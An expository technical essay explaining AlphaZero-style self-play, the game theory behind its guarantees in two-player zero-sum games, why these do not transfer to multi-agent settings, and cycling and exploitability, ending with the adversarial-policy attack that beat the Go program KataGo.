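# Why AlphaGo-Style Self-Play Does Not Carry Over to Multi-Agent Environments

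## What AlphaGo does, and in what sense it is a single-agent system

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind, a London AI company that is part of Google, built it. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that the best Go programs had been at about strong amateur level for years, and that experts in computer games had thought play of this quality was at least ten years away.

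Two successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, became even stronger through self-play, in which a learning system generates its experience by playing against copies of itself. The method needs no teacher, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Self-play is therefore a natural method to try in multi-agent environments, where several decision-makers act at once, as in traffic, trading, negotiation or a team of robots. Although Go has two players, a single learner makes every decision for both sides during training, so much of what makes other multi-agent environments difficult never comes up.

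### The training loop

AlphaZero, from 2017, has the simplest version of the method. It consists of a neural network (a large function with adjustable numerical parameters, written $\theta$) and a search procedure. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

$\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one per move, higher for moves that look more promising. The number $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In Go, where draws do not normally occur, $v = 0.2$ corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

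The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then improves on the network's proposal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a program that runs 800 simulations before each training move. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps through possible continuations, favouring moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that have a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, and that have led to good positions on average. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program counts how many simulations began with each available move and turns the counts into proportions, which form a second list of probabilities, $\mathbf{p}'$.

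$\mathbf{p}'$ tends to be better than $\mathbf{p}$ because $\mathbf{p}$ comes from a single evaluation of the current position, while $\mathbf{p}'$ draws on evaluations of hundreds of later positions. A move that looks attractive but loses a group of stones four turns later ends up with a poor average value, so later simulations choose it less often.

The program picks a move at random according to $\mathbf{p}'$, then runs the same search with the same network for the other side, and continues in this way until the game ends. (It also mixes some random noise into the proposals, so that it keeps trying moves the network currently rates poorly.) The rules of the game then supply the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game becomes a training example, made up of the position, the search probabilities and the final result. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

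$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a p'_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises a proposal that differs from what the search recommended. The third, with a small constant $c$, discourages extreme parameter values.

For example, suppose a position has three legal moves and the network proposes $\mathbf{p} = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ with $v = 0.1$. Of the 800 simulations, 160 begin with the first move, 560 with the second and 80 with the third, so $\mathbf{p}' = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. The player to move wins the game, so the forecast error is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The second term is about 1.14, and its minimum, reached when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\mathbf{p}'$, is about 0.80. The update therefore raises both the probability of the second move and $v$. When a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better proposal, so the same 800 simulations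 explore promising lines more deeply. The updated network plays the next games, and the process repeats.

For Go, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 34 hours and 21 million games, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games and 64 training the network. They supplied almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, which the search needs to work out what the board looks like after each move, when a game is over and who has won.

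### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind first trained the 2016 version of AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. The training data contained millions of positions from tens of thousands of games, according to Quanta Magazine (2018). AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games and started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A comparison network that DeepMind trained on human games learned faster at first but ended up weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

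AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best player found so far, and replaced that player only when a newer version beat it in 55% of their games. AlphaZero always plays with its latest parameters. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent position. AlphaZero does not, because this is untrue of chess. AlphaZero also estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws.

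In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40 and the shogi program Elmo by 90 to 8, with two draws. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the match had used a year-old version of Stockfish, too little memory and an odd time limit of one minute per move. DeepMind reran the match under conditions closer to those of a computer chess championship, and over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

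### Policies, games and equilibria

Describing exactly what kind of problem AlphaZero solves requires a few terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward by trial and error.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Play rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each" is a policy, and so is AlphaZero's list $\mathbf{p}$ taken over all positions. A reward is a number that the learner, or agent, receives after acting. In Go it is 0 after every move except the last, when it is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

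A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent in an environment with unchanging rules, such as a robot finding its way through a warehouse with fixed shelves. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

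A Markov game is the same model with several agents. The next state depends on everyone's actions, $p(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$, and each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$, which may also depend on everyone's actions. Two robots in the same warehouse, each with its own deliveries to make, are playing a Markov game. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) treats the two-player case in which both players act simultaneously, one trying to maximize the total reward and the other to minimize it. Go fits this form if the player who is waiting has just one dummy action.

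Markov games fall into classes by how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss, as in Go. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, as when two robots carry a table up a staircase and either both succeed or both fail. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first.

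A best response is a policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. Against someone who plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, paper earns 0.4 points a round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.4, so the best response is to play paper every time.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other stays silent and from five years to three if the other confesses.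 The only equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and it need not be the only one. Stag Hunt, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses to study failures of cooperation, has one equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which neither does.

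### How two players become one agent

By these definitions, Go is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Self-play turns it into something close to a Markov decision process, and Murphy gives the formula for the conversion.

The first step is to let one policy play both sides. We can write a chess position as $s = (x, y)$, where $x$ records the first player's pieces and $y$ the second player's. To choose a move for the second player, we swap the two parts to get $\psi(s) = (y, x)$ and apply the same policy to the result. AlphaZero builds this swap into its input. Its network receives the board as a stack of grids in which the pieces of the player to move always come before the opponent's, so the same parameters can play either side.

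Now take the point of view of one seat, $i$, and let $\pi$ be the shared policy. The probability that state $s'$ follows when this player takes action $a^i$ is

$$p^{\pi}(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^j} \pi(a^j \mid \psi(s))\, p(s' \mid s, a^i, a^j)$$

The sum runs over every action $a^j$ open to the opponent. The first factor is the probability that the copy in the other seat chooses that action, and the second is the probability that the rules of the game then lead to the next state. The left-hand side contains only a state, one agent's action and a next state, which is the form a Markov decision process requires, with the opponent treated as part of the environment.

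Suppose a program is considering a move, and its copy would answer with reply X 70% of the time and reply Y 30% of the time. Go has no chance events, so each pair of moves leads to exactly one board. For the program, the move therefore leads to the X board with probability 0.7 and the Y board with probability 0.3. If those boards are worth +0.2 and −0.6, the move is worth $0.7 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = -0.04$. A learner could estimate this value by playing the move many times and averaging the results, without representing an opponent. Murphy notes that ordinary single-agent methods apply from this point on.

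AlphaZero's search does account for the opponent's interests to some extent, since in each simulation it picks moves for both sides according to what is good for the side to move. But it uses its own network to choose the opponent's moves, so there is still only one decision-maker. As the superscript in $p^\pi$ indicates, this environment depends on $\pi$, so it changes whenever training changes $\pi$. These changes do no lasting harm only under special conditions.

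### Two ways of counting agents

Sources differ on whether they treat Go as a multi-agent problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists Go among the renowned achievements of multi-agent research, along with backgammon, chess, two-player poker and StarCraft. Plaat contrasts the two-agent games in *Learning to Play* with the single-agent perspective of most textbooks, whose typical problems are path finding and robot planning. A short survey by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, calls self-play a cornerstone of multi-agent learning, but it uses the term loosely, for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm. Murphy discusses AlphaZero's search in a chapter on planning and its self-play in the chapter on multi-agent learning.

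AlphaZero is multi-agent if we count the players in the game, since Go has two with opposite rewards, but single-agent if we count the separate learners or decision-makers that the training process has to deal with. The second definition is more useful for judging whether the method will work elsewhere, because most of the trouble with other agents comes from the fact that someone else, or some other training process, determines what they do.

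The single-agent label refers only to AlphaGo's training. In the Seoul match it faced a second agent, Lee Sedol, who was not a copy of it. Training against copies of itself prepared AlphaGo for opponents it had never met because of a guarantee specific to two-player zero-sum games.

The famous results listed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* all come from two-player games of pure conflict. To check whether the pattern was broader, the paper sorted multi-agent research by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations to it by field. Machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, against 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The paper calls this method a rough proxy, but the gap is wide. It also argues that pure conflict is rare, both among possible games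 and in the real world. So the successes come mostly from a small class of problems, which researchers favoured partly because it is unusually tractable.

### What the reduction takes for granted

Self-play in the style of AlphaZero rests on five assumptions. Go satisfies all of them, and few other multi-agent environments do.

1. One learner supplies every player. The designers hold the parameters for both sides, and each update changes both sides together. A trading program, by contrast, faces rivals that other firms train separately and on their own schedules.

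2. There are two players, and their interests are exactly opposed. The merging drivers break this assumption because they share an interest in avoiding a crash, and a third driver would break it again.

3. Everything that matters is visible to both players. Murray Campbell, an IBM computer scientist, drew this contrast in a commentary on AlphaZero that Scientific American reported: board games show the players all the information they need, whereas poker players cannot see some of their opponents' cards. The formula above depends on this. A program that does not know the full state $s$ cannot work out what its copy would do there.

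4. The rules are known and fixed. AlphaZero's search cannot look ahead without them. Of the two conditions, "known" is the easier to relax, since MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learned its own model of how the game unfolds and still played Go, chess and shogi extremely well. It did so in games whose rules stayed the same from training to play.

5. Success does not depend on a partner's habits. A strong Go move needs no cooperation from the player across the board. In cooperative games, according to *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), self-play often settles on a brittle policy that struggles with unfamiliar partners. Two copies of a robot may learn to pass each other on the left in a corridor and never collide, then walk straight into a robot from another laboratory that learned to pass on the right.

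## Why self-play is enough in a two-player zero-sum game

A policy that has only ever played copies of itself might be good at beating those copies and nothing else. In two-player zero-sum games there is a mathematical reason to expect more. The argument has four premises:

1. Every finite game of this kind has a value, an average result that each side can secure whatever the other side does.
2. A policy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium secures the value.
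3. If self-play reaches a point where neither seat can do better against the other, that point is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Self-play reaches such a point.

If all four premises hold, the final policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, including those it never met in training. The third premise restates the definition of a Nash equilibrium, and the first two are theorems. Whether the fourth holds depends on the learning algorithm and the size of the game. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) accordingly limits the guarantee to self-play that reaches a Nash equilibrium.

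### The value of a game

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose action A or B at the same time, and Column then pays Row the amount in the table. A negative amount means Row pays Column.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays B | −1 | 1 |

If Row had to announce an action first, Column would pick the other one and Row would lose 1. If Column had to announce first, it would choose B and lose 1, since it would lose 2 with A. So Row's payoff is −1 or 1 depending on who commits first, and neither number describes the game when the players move together.

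Randomising closes this gap. Let Row play A with probability $p$. If Column plays A, Row earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average. If Column plays B, Row earns $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$ on average. The first amount rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p = 2/5$, where both are $1/5$. With this policy, Row earns an average of $1/5$ a round whatever Column does, even if Row announces the policy in advance. The same calculation for Column gives a probability of $2/5$ for A, and with that policy Column never loses more than $1/5$ a round on average.

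John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way. Write $u(x,y)$ for Row's average payoff when Row uses policy $x$ and Column uses policy $y$. The minimax theorem is

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

The left side is the most that Row can guarantee when Column knows $x$ and picks the reply that is worst for Row. The middle expression is the least that Column can concede when Row knows $y$. Both equal the minimax value $v$, which is $1/5$ here.

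The theorem also covers games with many moves and games with hidden cards, because a complete plan for the whole game can count as a single action. Kuhn poker, a toy game with two players and three cards, gives each player 64 such plans, so Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats it as a 64 by 64 table like the one above. The table for Go is vastly larger but still finite, so Go has a value. Black moves first and White receives a fractional number of points in compensation, which rules out draws, so perfect play by both sides always gives the win to the same colour. If two players play twice and swap colours, the two values cancel, and an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average over the pair of games.

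A policy that secures the value may earn much less than it could against a weak opponent. If Column always played A, Row could earn 2 a round by always playing A, while the policy with $p = 2/5$ would still average only $1/5$. That policy guarantees Row an average of at least $v$, but to profit fully from an opponent's mistakes, Row has to leave the equilibrium and risk averaging less than $v$.

### Why a copy can stand in for a stranger

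Suppose one training run ends in the equilibrium $(x, y)$, and a run in another laboratory ends in the equilibrium $(x', y')$. Then

$$u(x,y) \;\ge\; u(x',y) \;\ge\; u(x',y')$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$, so Row cannot gain by switching to $x'$. The second holds because $y'$ is a best response to $x'$, so any other policy, including $y$, leaves Row with at least as much. Swapping the two runs gives $u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$. Together, the two chains imply that all four numbers are equal, so every equilibrium of the game has the same value.

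It follows that equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that Row's policy from one and Column's policy from another also form an equilibrium. Suppose Row plays $x$ from the first laboratory and Column plays $y'$ from the second, two policies that have never played each other. No policy earns Row more than $v$ against $y'$, because $(x',y')$ is an equilibrium, and no policy holds $x$ below $v$, because $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium. So $(x,y')$ is also an equilibrium.

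Row earns at least $v$ against the stranger, even if the stranger isn't playing an equilibrium policy, because $y$ is already the most damaging reply to $x$ and Row still earns $v$ against it. Training against a copy is therefore enough, since at an equilibrium no opponent is harder for that policy than its copy.

The second inequality depends on the zero-sum condition, which makes Column's best response for itself also the worst reply for Row. With a third player or partly shared interests, that step fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

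In practice training stops near an equilibrium at best, but the guarantee weakens gradually with distance from it. If Row plays A with probability $p = 0.45$ instead of $0.4$, an opponent who always plays B holds Row to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. Row's exploitability, which is how far its payoff falls below the game's value against an opponent trained to beat it, is then $0.1$. At $p = 0.5$ it is $0.2$. MacQueen and Wright use a related measure, vulnerability, which is the drop from a player's payoff in training to its payoff against the worst possible new opponents. If $p = 0.5$ and Row's training partner plays A two fifths of the time, Row still averages $1/5$ in training, so the problem would not show up in its training results. Against a new opponent who always plays B, Row would average 0.

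### One value, often many equilibria

The proof above shows that the value of a zero-sum game is unique, but it doesn't rule out many policies achieving that value. The game may therefore have more than one Nash equilibrium, even though people commonly speak of "the" Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies is a game in which both players show one side of a coin, and Row wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show each side half the time, and the value is 0. If Row also has a safe action that scores 0 whatever Column does, Row can use it any share of the time, from never to always, as long as it splits the remaining rounds equally between heads and tails. Each of these policies is part of an equilibrium. Kuhn poker has a similar family of equilibria. The first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from 0 to one third, as long as the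 rate of betting with the highest card rises in proportion, and its average loss is always $1/18$ of a chip per hand.

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) examines which equilibrium different algorithms find when a game has many, using six small games whose equilibria are all known exactly. In Kuhn poker, regularized Nash dynamics (the method behind DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego) ended with a bluffing rate of 18%, while CFR+, a standard method for solving poker games, ended with 7%. Leal then generated 180 random games that each had many equilibria. Regularized Nash dynamics found the most evenly randomised equilibrium in every game where both methods converged, while CFR+ found a less random one in 94% of them. Which equilibrium was found depended on the algorithm, not the random seed.

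Designers can also choose the equilibrium deliberately. Regularized Nash dynamics penalises the learner for moving away from a reference policy, which training updates periodically. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) started this reference at a chosen equilibrium and found that self-play ended close to it, with an average error of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

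The argument for self-play still holds, because two laboratories may train programs that bluff at quite different rates, but each program still secures the value against the other. All members of the family earn the same against a best-responding opponent. They differ only against opponents who make mistakes, and in Leal's games the difference was always less than 0.02. The more random policy did better against such opponents in Kuhn poker, but neither choice was consistently better in the simpler games.

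### A fixed target for a changing opponent

Because the copy changes with every update, Murphy describes AlphaZero's task as a non-stationary single-agent problem. This could make learning difficult, since the best reply to the current copy can change completely from one update to the next. In the game with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1, if Column plays A 60% of the time, Row's best reply is to always play A. Column's best reply is then to always play B, and Row should then switch to B.

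The solution of the game depends only on the payoffs, so it stays at $2/5$ throughout. A learner therefore has a fixed target if its updates aim at the solution and not just at the latest copy of itself. It is easiest to see how updates can do this in games where the players take turns and both see everything.

Consider a game with a pile of stones in which each player in turn takes one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. We can solve it from the end, a method known as backward induction. With no stones left, the player to move has already lost. With one or two stones, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three, either choice leaves the opponent one or two stones, so the player to move loses. The next positions follow in the same way:

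| Stones left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the player to move | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Winning move | none | take 1 | take 2 | none | take 1 | take 2 | none |

The rule for filling in the table is $V(s) = \max_a \big(-V(s_a)\big)$, where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player who moved there. Neither player needs to randomise, because each sees the other's move before replying. The same procedure would solve chess and Go in principle, as Murphy notes, but Go has around $10^{170}$ legal positions.

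Suppose a learner starts with random guesses in this table and plays against a copy of itself. Early on, the copy might mistakenly take one stone when two are left. Against that copy, a pile of three looks like a win for the player to move, who can take one, let the copy take one, and take the last. Once the copy learns to take both stones, the pile of three becomes a loss and stays one. If the learner recomputes every entry from the entries before it, the entry for one stone is right after the first pass, and all entries up to $k$ stones are right after $k$ passes, whatever the initial guesses were. The opponent changes only until its mistakes are gone, and the corrections spread from the end of the game, where the rules alone decide the result.

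AlphaZero's training works in broadly the same way. Each game gives it a final result that the network's parameters cannot change, and the search uses information about later positions to evaluate earlier ones. Plaat calls this a natural curriculum, in which the learner meets easy examples before hard ones.

When both players move at once, a maximum over one player's moves is no longer the right operation. Lloyd Shapley solved this case in 1953 by replacing it with the minimax value of a small table at each state:

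$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big[R(s,a^1,a^2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a^1,a^2)\,V(s')\Big]$$

For each pair of actions, the bracket contains the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and "val" is the minimax value of the resulting table. The equation contains no $\pi$, so unlike the probability $p^\pi$ in the first section, it does not depend on how anyone currently plays.

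Garrido-Merchán works through an example with two states and $\gamma = 0.9$, in which play alternates between the states whatever the players do. The first state's payoff table is matching pennies, which has value 0. The second state's table has payoffs 0 and 3 in one row and 2 and −1 in the other, and has value 1. By Shapley's equation, each state's value is the value of its own table plus 0.9 times the other state's value. The only solution is about 4.74 for the first state and 5.26 for the second. A learner that starts from zeros and applies the equation repeatedly gets $(0, 1)$, then $(0.9, 1)$, then $(0.9, 1.81)$. Its largest error falls by a tenth each time, from 5.26 to 4.74, then to 4.26 and 3.84.

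The error shrinks like this in every such game. If no entry of a payoff table changes by more than $\delta$, the value of the table cannot change by more than $\delta$, because a policy that secured $v$ before still secures at least $v - \delta$. Future values are multiplied by $\gamma$, so each pass multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting point. Garrido-Merchán shows that no similar equation gives this guarantee when interests are neither opposed nor identical, because a table may then have several equilibria with different payoffs.

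### What is proved and what is observed

Premise 4 has been proven for small games, where a program can store a separate entry for every situation. When the rules are known, backward induction and Shapley's repeated calculation both reach the exact solution. When the rules are unknown, minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, estimates the same quantities from play. In 1999, Csaba Szepesvári and Littman proved that minimax-Q converges if it gets enough experience of every combination of actions and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

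There is also a proof for players that simply learn from their own results. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single fixed policy would have beaten what it actually did, per round. Suppose that after many rounds of self-play Row and Column both have regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be their average policies over all the rounds, and $\bar{u}$ Row's average payoff. Low regret for each player means that

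$$\max_x u(x,\bar{y}) \le \bar{u} + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_y u(\bar{x},y) \ge \bar{u} - \varepsilon$$

The left-hand quantity is at least $v$, so $\bar{u}$ is at least $v - \varepsilon$, and the average policy $\bar{x}$ secures at least $v - 2\varepsilon$ against any opponent. Garrido-Merchán tested this on rock-paper-scissors with regret matching, a rule that favours the actions a player most regrets not having used. After 20,000 rounds the average policy was $(0.334, 0.329, 0.337)$, with an exploitability of 0.014. The latest policies kept cycling, which is consistent with the proof because it covers only the average.

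Even in small games, convergence depends on the details of the method. With its default settings, the program in Leal's steering experiments failed to converge to the equilibrium of one of the simplest games, and its final policies had an exploitability of about 0.18. With a step size a quarter as large and a longer run, the exploitability fell to 0.00004.

No such proof covers AlphaZero. It cannot store $10^{170}$ entries, so it uses a neural network, in which an update that improves the evaluation of one position can worsen the evaluation of another. It trains only on positions that its own games reach, and it searches a tiny fraction of the possible continuations from each one. Its value estimates are trained on the results of games between imperfect copies, whereas backward induction uses the results of perfect play.

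The evidence that AlphaZero works well is therefore its match results, which show how it does against particular opponents, while the guarantee concerns the worst possible opponent. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, in which case an equilibrium player would never lose. AlphaZero lost six games in its 1,000-game rematch against Stockfish, so if the experts are right, it was not playing an equilibrium policy, even though it was far stronger than Stockfish.

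*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests whether standard self-play recovers perfect play in games where the perfect moves are known. It cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that self-play programs of this type can become champions without becoming experts. The difficulty is greatest in games such as Nim, in which players remove objects from several heaps and the right move depends on an exact pattern across the whole position. In the pile-of-stones game, the pattern is that a player left to move with a multiple of three stones loses against correct play. A network that has learned such a pattern only roughly will beat most opponents but lose to one who knows the rule. According to Trudeau and Bowling, also cited in the paper, part of the cause is that when every training game begins from the opening position, the network gets weaker training on the important positions deep in the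 game.

Sources differ in how confident they sound about self-play because they are discussing different things. Garrido-Merchán's statement that "everything works" in the two-player zero-sum case refers to Shapley's equation and to algorithms that apply it in tables. Plaat is impressed that one architecture went from zero knowledge to beating chess and shogi programs refined over decades. Murphy warns that training against the current copy can lead to overfitting, and that people have since beaten supposedly superhuman Go programs. These statements are compatible because the theory establishes that a safe policy exists and that some learning methods find it, but not that a particular trained network is close to that policy, which has to be tested.

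One can test how exploitable a trained network is by training a new program solely to beat it. Once the network is fixed, its opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so single-agent methods apply. The best possible opponent can be computed exactly in Kuhn poker but only approximated in Go. In Go, the new program's winnings are therefore a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win, and its failure to win is only weak evidence that the network cannot be beaten.

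## Cycling and exploitable weaknesses in zero-sum self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy, but a learner that trains only against its latest copy may never reach one. It can cycle through a series of policies and return to the one it started with. It can also become very strong and still have weaknesses that its copy never attacks. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the full cycle, and the clearest evidence of hidden weaknesses comes from Go.

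### Best responses that go round for ever

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each update switches it to the best response to its current policy. The best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so the fourth policy is rock again. Each new policy beats the one before it in every round, but exploitability does not fall as training continues. The value of the game is 0, and each of these policies loses 1 a round to its best response, so its exploitability is always 1, the highest possible.

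The average of all the policies does much better. Of the first 100, 34 play rock, 33 play paper and 33 play scissors. The best reply to a player who mixes the actions in those proportions is paper, which earns only $0.34 - 0.33 = 0.01$ a round. With more training, the average approaches the equilibrium of one third each.

Averaging works here only because the three actions are symmetric. Suppose rock now scores 2 against scissors, while every other win still scores 1. The best responses cycle in the same order, so their average still plays each action one third of the time. But the equilibrium is now to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against the average, rock scores $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$ a round, and more training does not reduce this. To fix the problem in general, the learner has to train against something other than its latest copy.

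### Fictitious play and no-regret learning

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the other has used each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a learner that begins with rock plays paper next, as before. The history is then half rock and half paper. Against that mix, paper earns an average of 0.5 a round and scissors earns 0, so the learner plays paper again. A learner that responded only to its latest copy would have switched to scissors. As the history grows, each new round changes the frequencies less. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, including the lopsided version above.

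The current policy does not converge. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds, and each player's share of heads ended at 0.5025, close to the equilibrium share of 0.5. Yet in every round each player committed to one side of the coin, in runs that grew longer over time, so an opponent who knew the current policy could have won every round.

No-regret learning is a broader family of methods. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. Regret matching is an example, and so is multiplicative weights, which sets

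$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, U(a)\big)$$

where $U(a)$ is the total that action $a$ would have earned over all past rounds and $\eta$ is the step size. By the earlier argument about regret, the average policies of two such learners approach equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but their latest policies can move away from it.

Garrido-Merchán, for example, simulated two multiplicative-weights learners playing rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1. They started near the equilibrium, with probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) for rock, paper and scissors. After 2,000 steps, their distance from equilibrium had risen from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first learner's probability of rock had fallen from 0.4 to 0.138. This distance is 0 when both learners play each action one third of the time and about 2.2 when each always plays a single action. In the limit of very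 small steps, the policy instead follows a closed loop around the equilibrium.

Average reward, the usual training metric, does not show whether the learner has converged, is cycling, or is spiralling away from equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so any policy earns exactly 0 on average against a copy of itself, whether it plays each move a third of the time or always plays rock. The reward curve is therefore flat at zero in all three cases. Exploitability distinguishes them, but measuring it takes much more work than reading a log.

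Designers can get around the problem by using the average policy instead of the latest one. Averaging the parameters of many neural networks does not average their policies, so neural fictitious self-play trains a second network to imitate everything the learner has done so far. Designers can also change the update so that the latest policy converges too. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a game in which one player picks a number $x$ and earns $xy$, while the other picks $y$ and earns $-xy$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players start at 1 and keep taking small steps that improve their own payoffs, their distance from the equilibrium grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. If each player first takes a trial step and then uses the direction that looks best from there, the distance falls to 0.52.

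Cycling also occurs when the learners are neural networks. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) compared several forms of self-play in a simple environment. Some used only the latest copy of the learner as an opponent, and others also used its past versions. The policies cycled during training under various forms of self-play, so adding past versions is not always enough to prevent this.

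### Beating a superhuman Go program

There is some reason to expect less cycling in Go. Czarnecki and colleagues have argued that real games become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found an exception in KataGo, David Wu's open-source program that learns through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 GPU.

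The team froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. It started from random play and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it improved, it faced stronger versions, and then versions that searched more.

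The first adversary took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in training. The team then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

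A second adversary, trained against the protected program with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. This adversary also beat the original KataGo without the passing rule:

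| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

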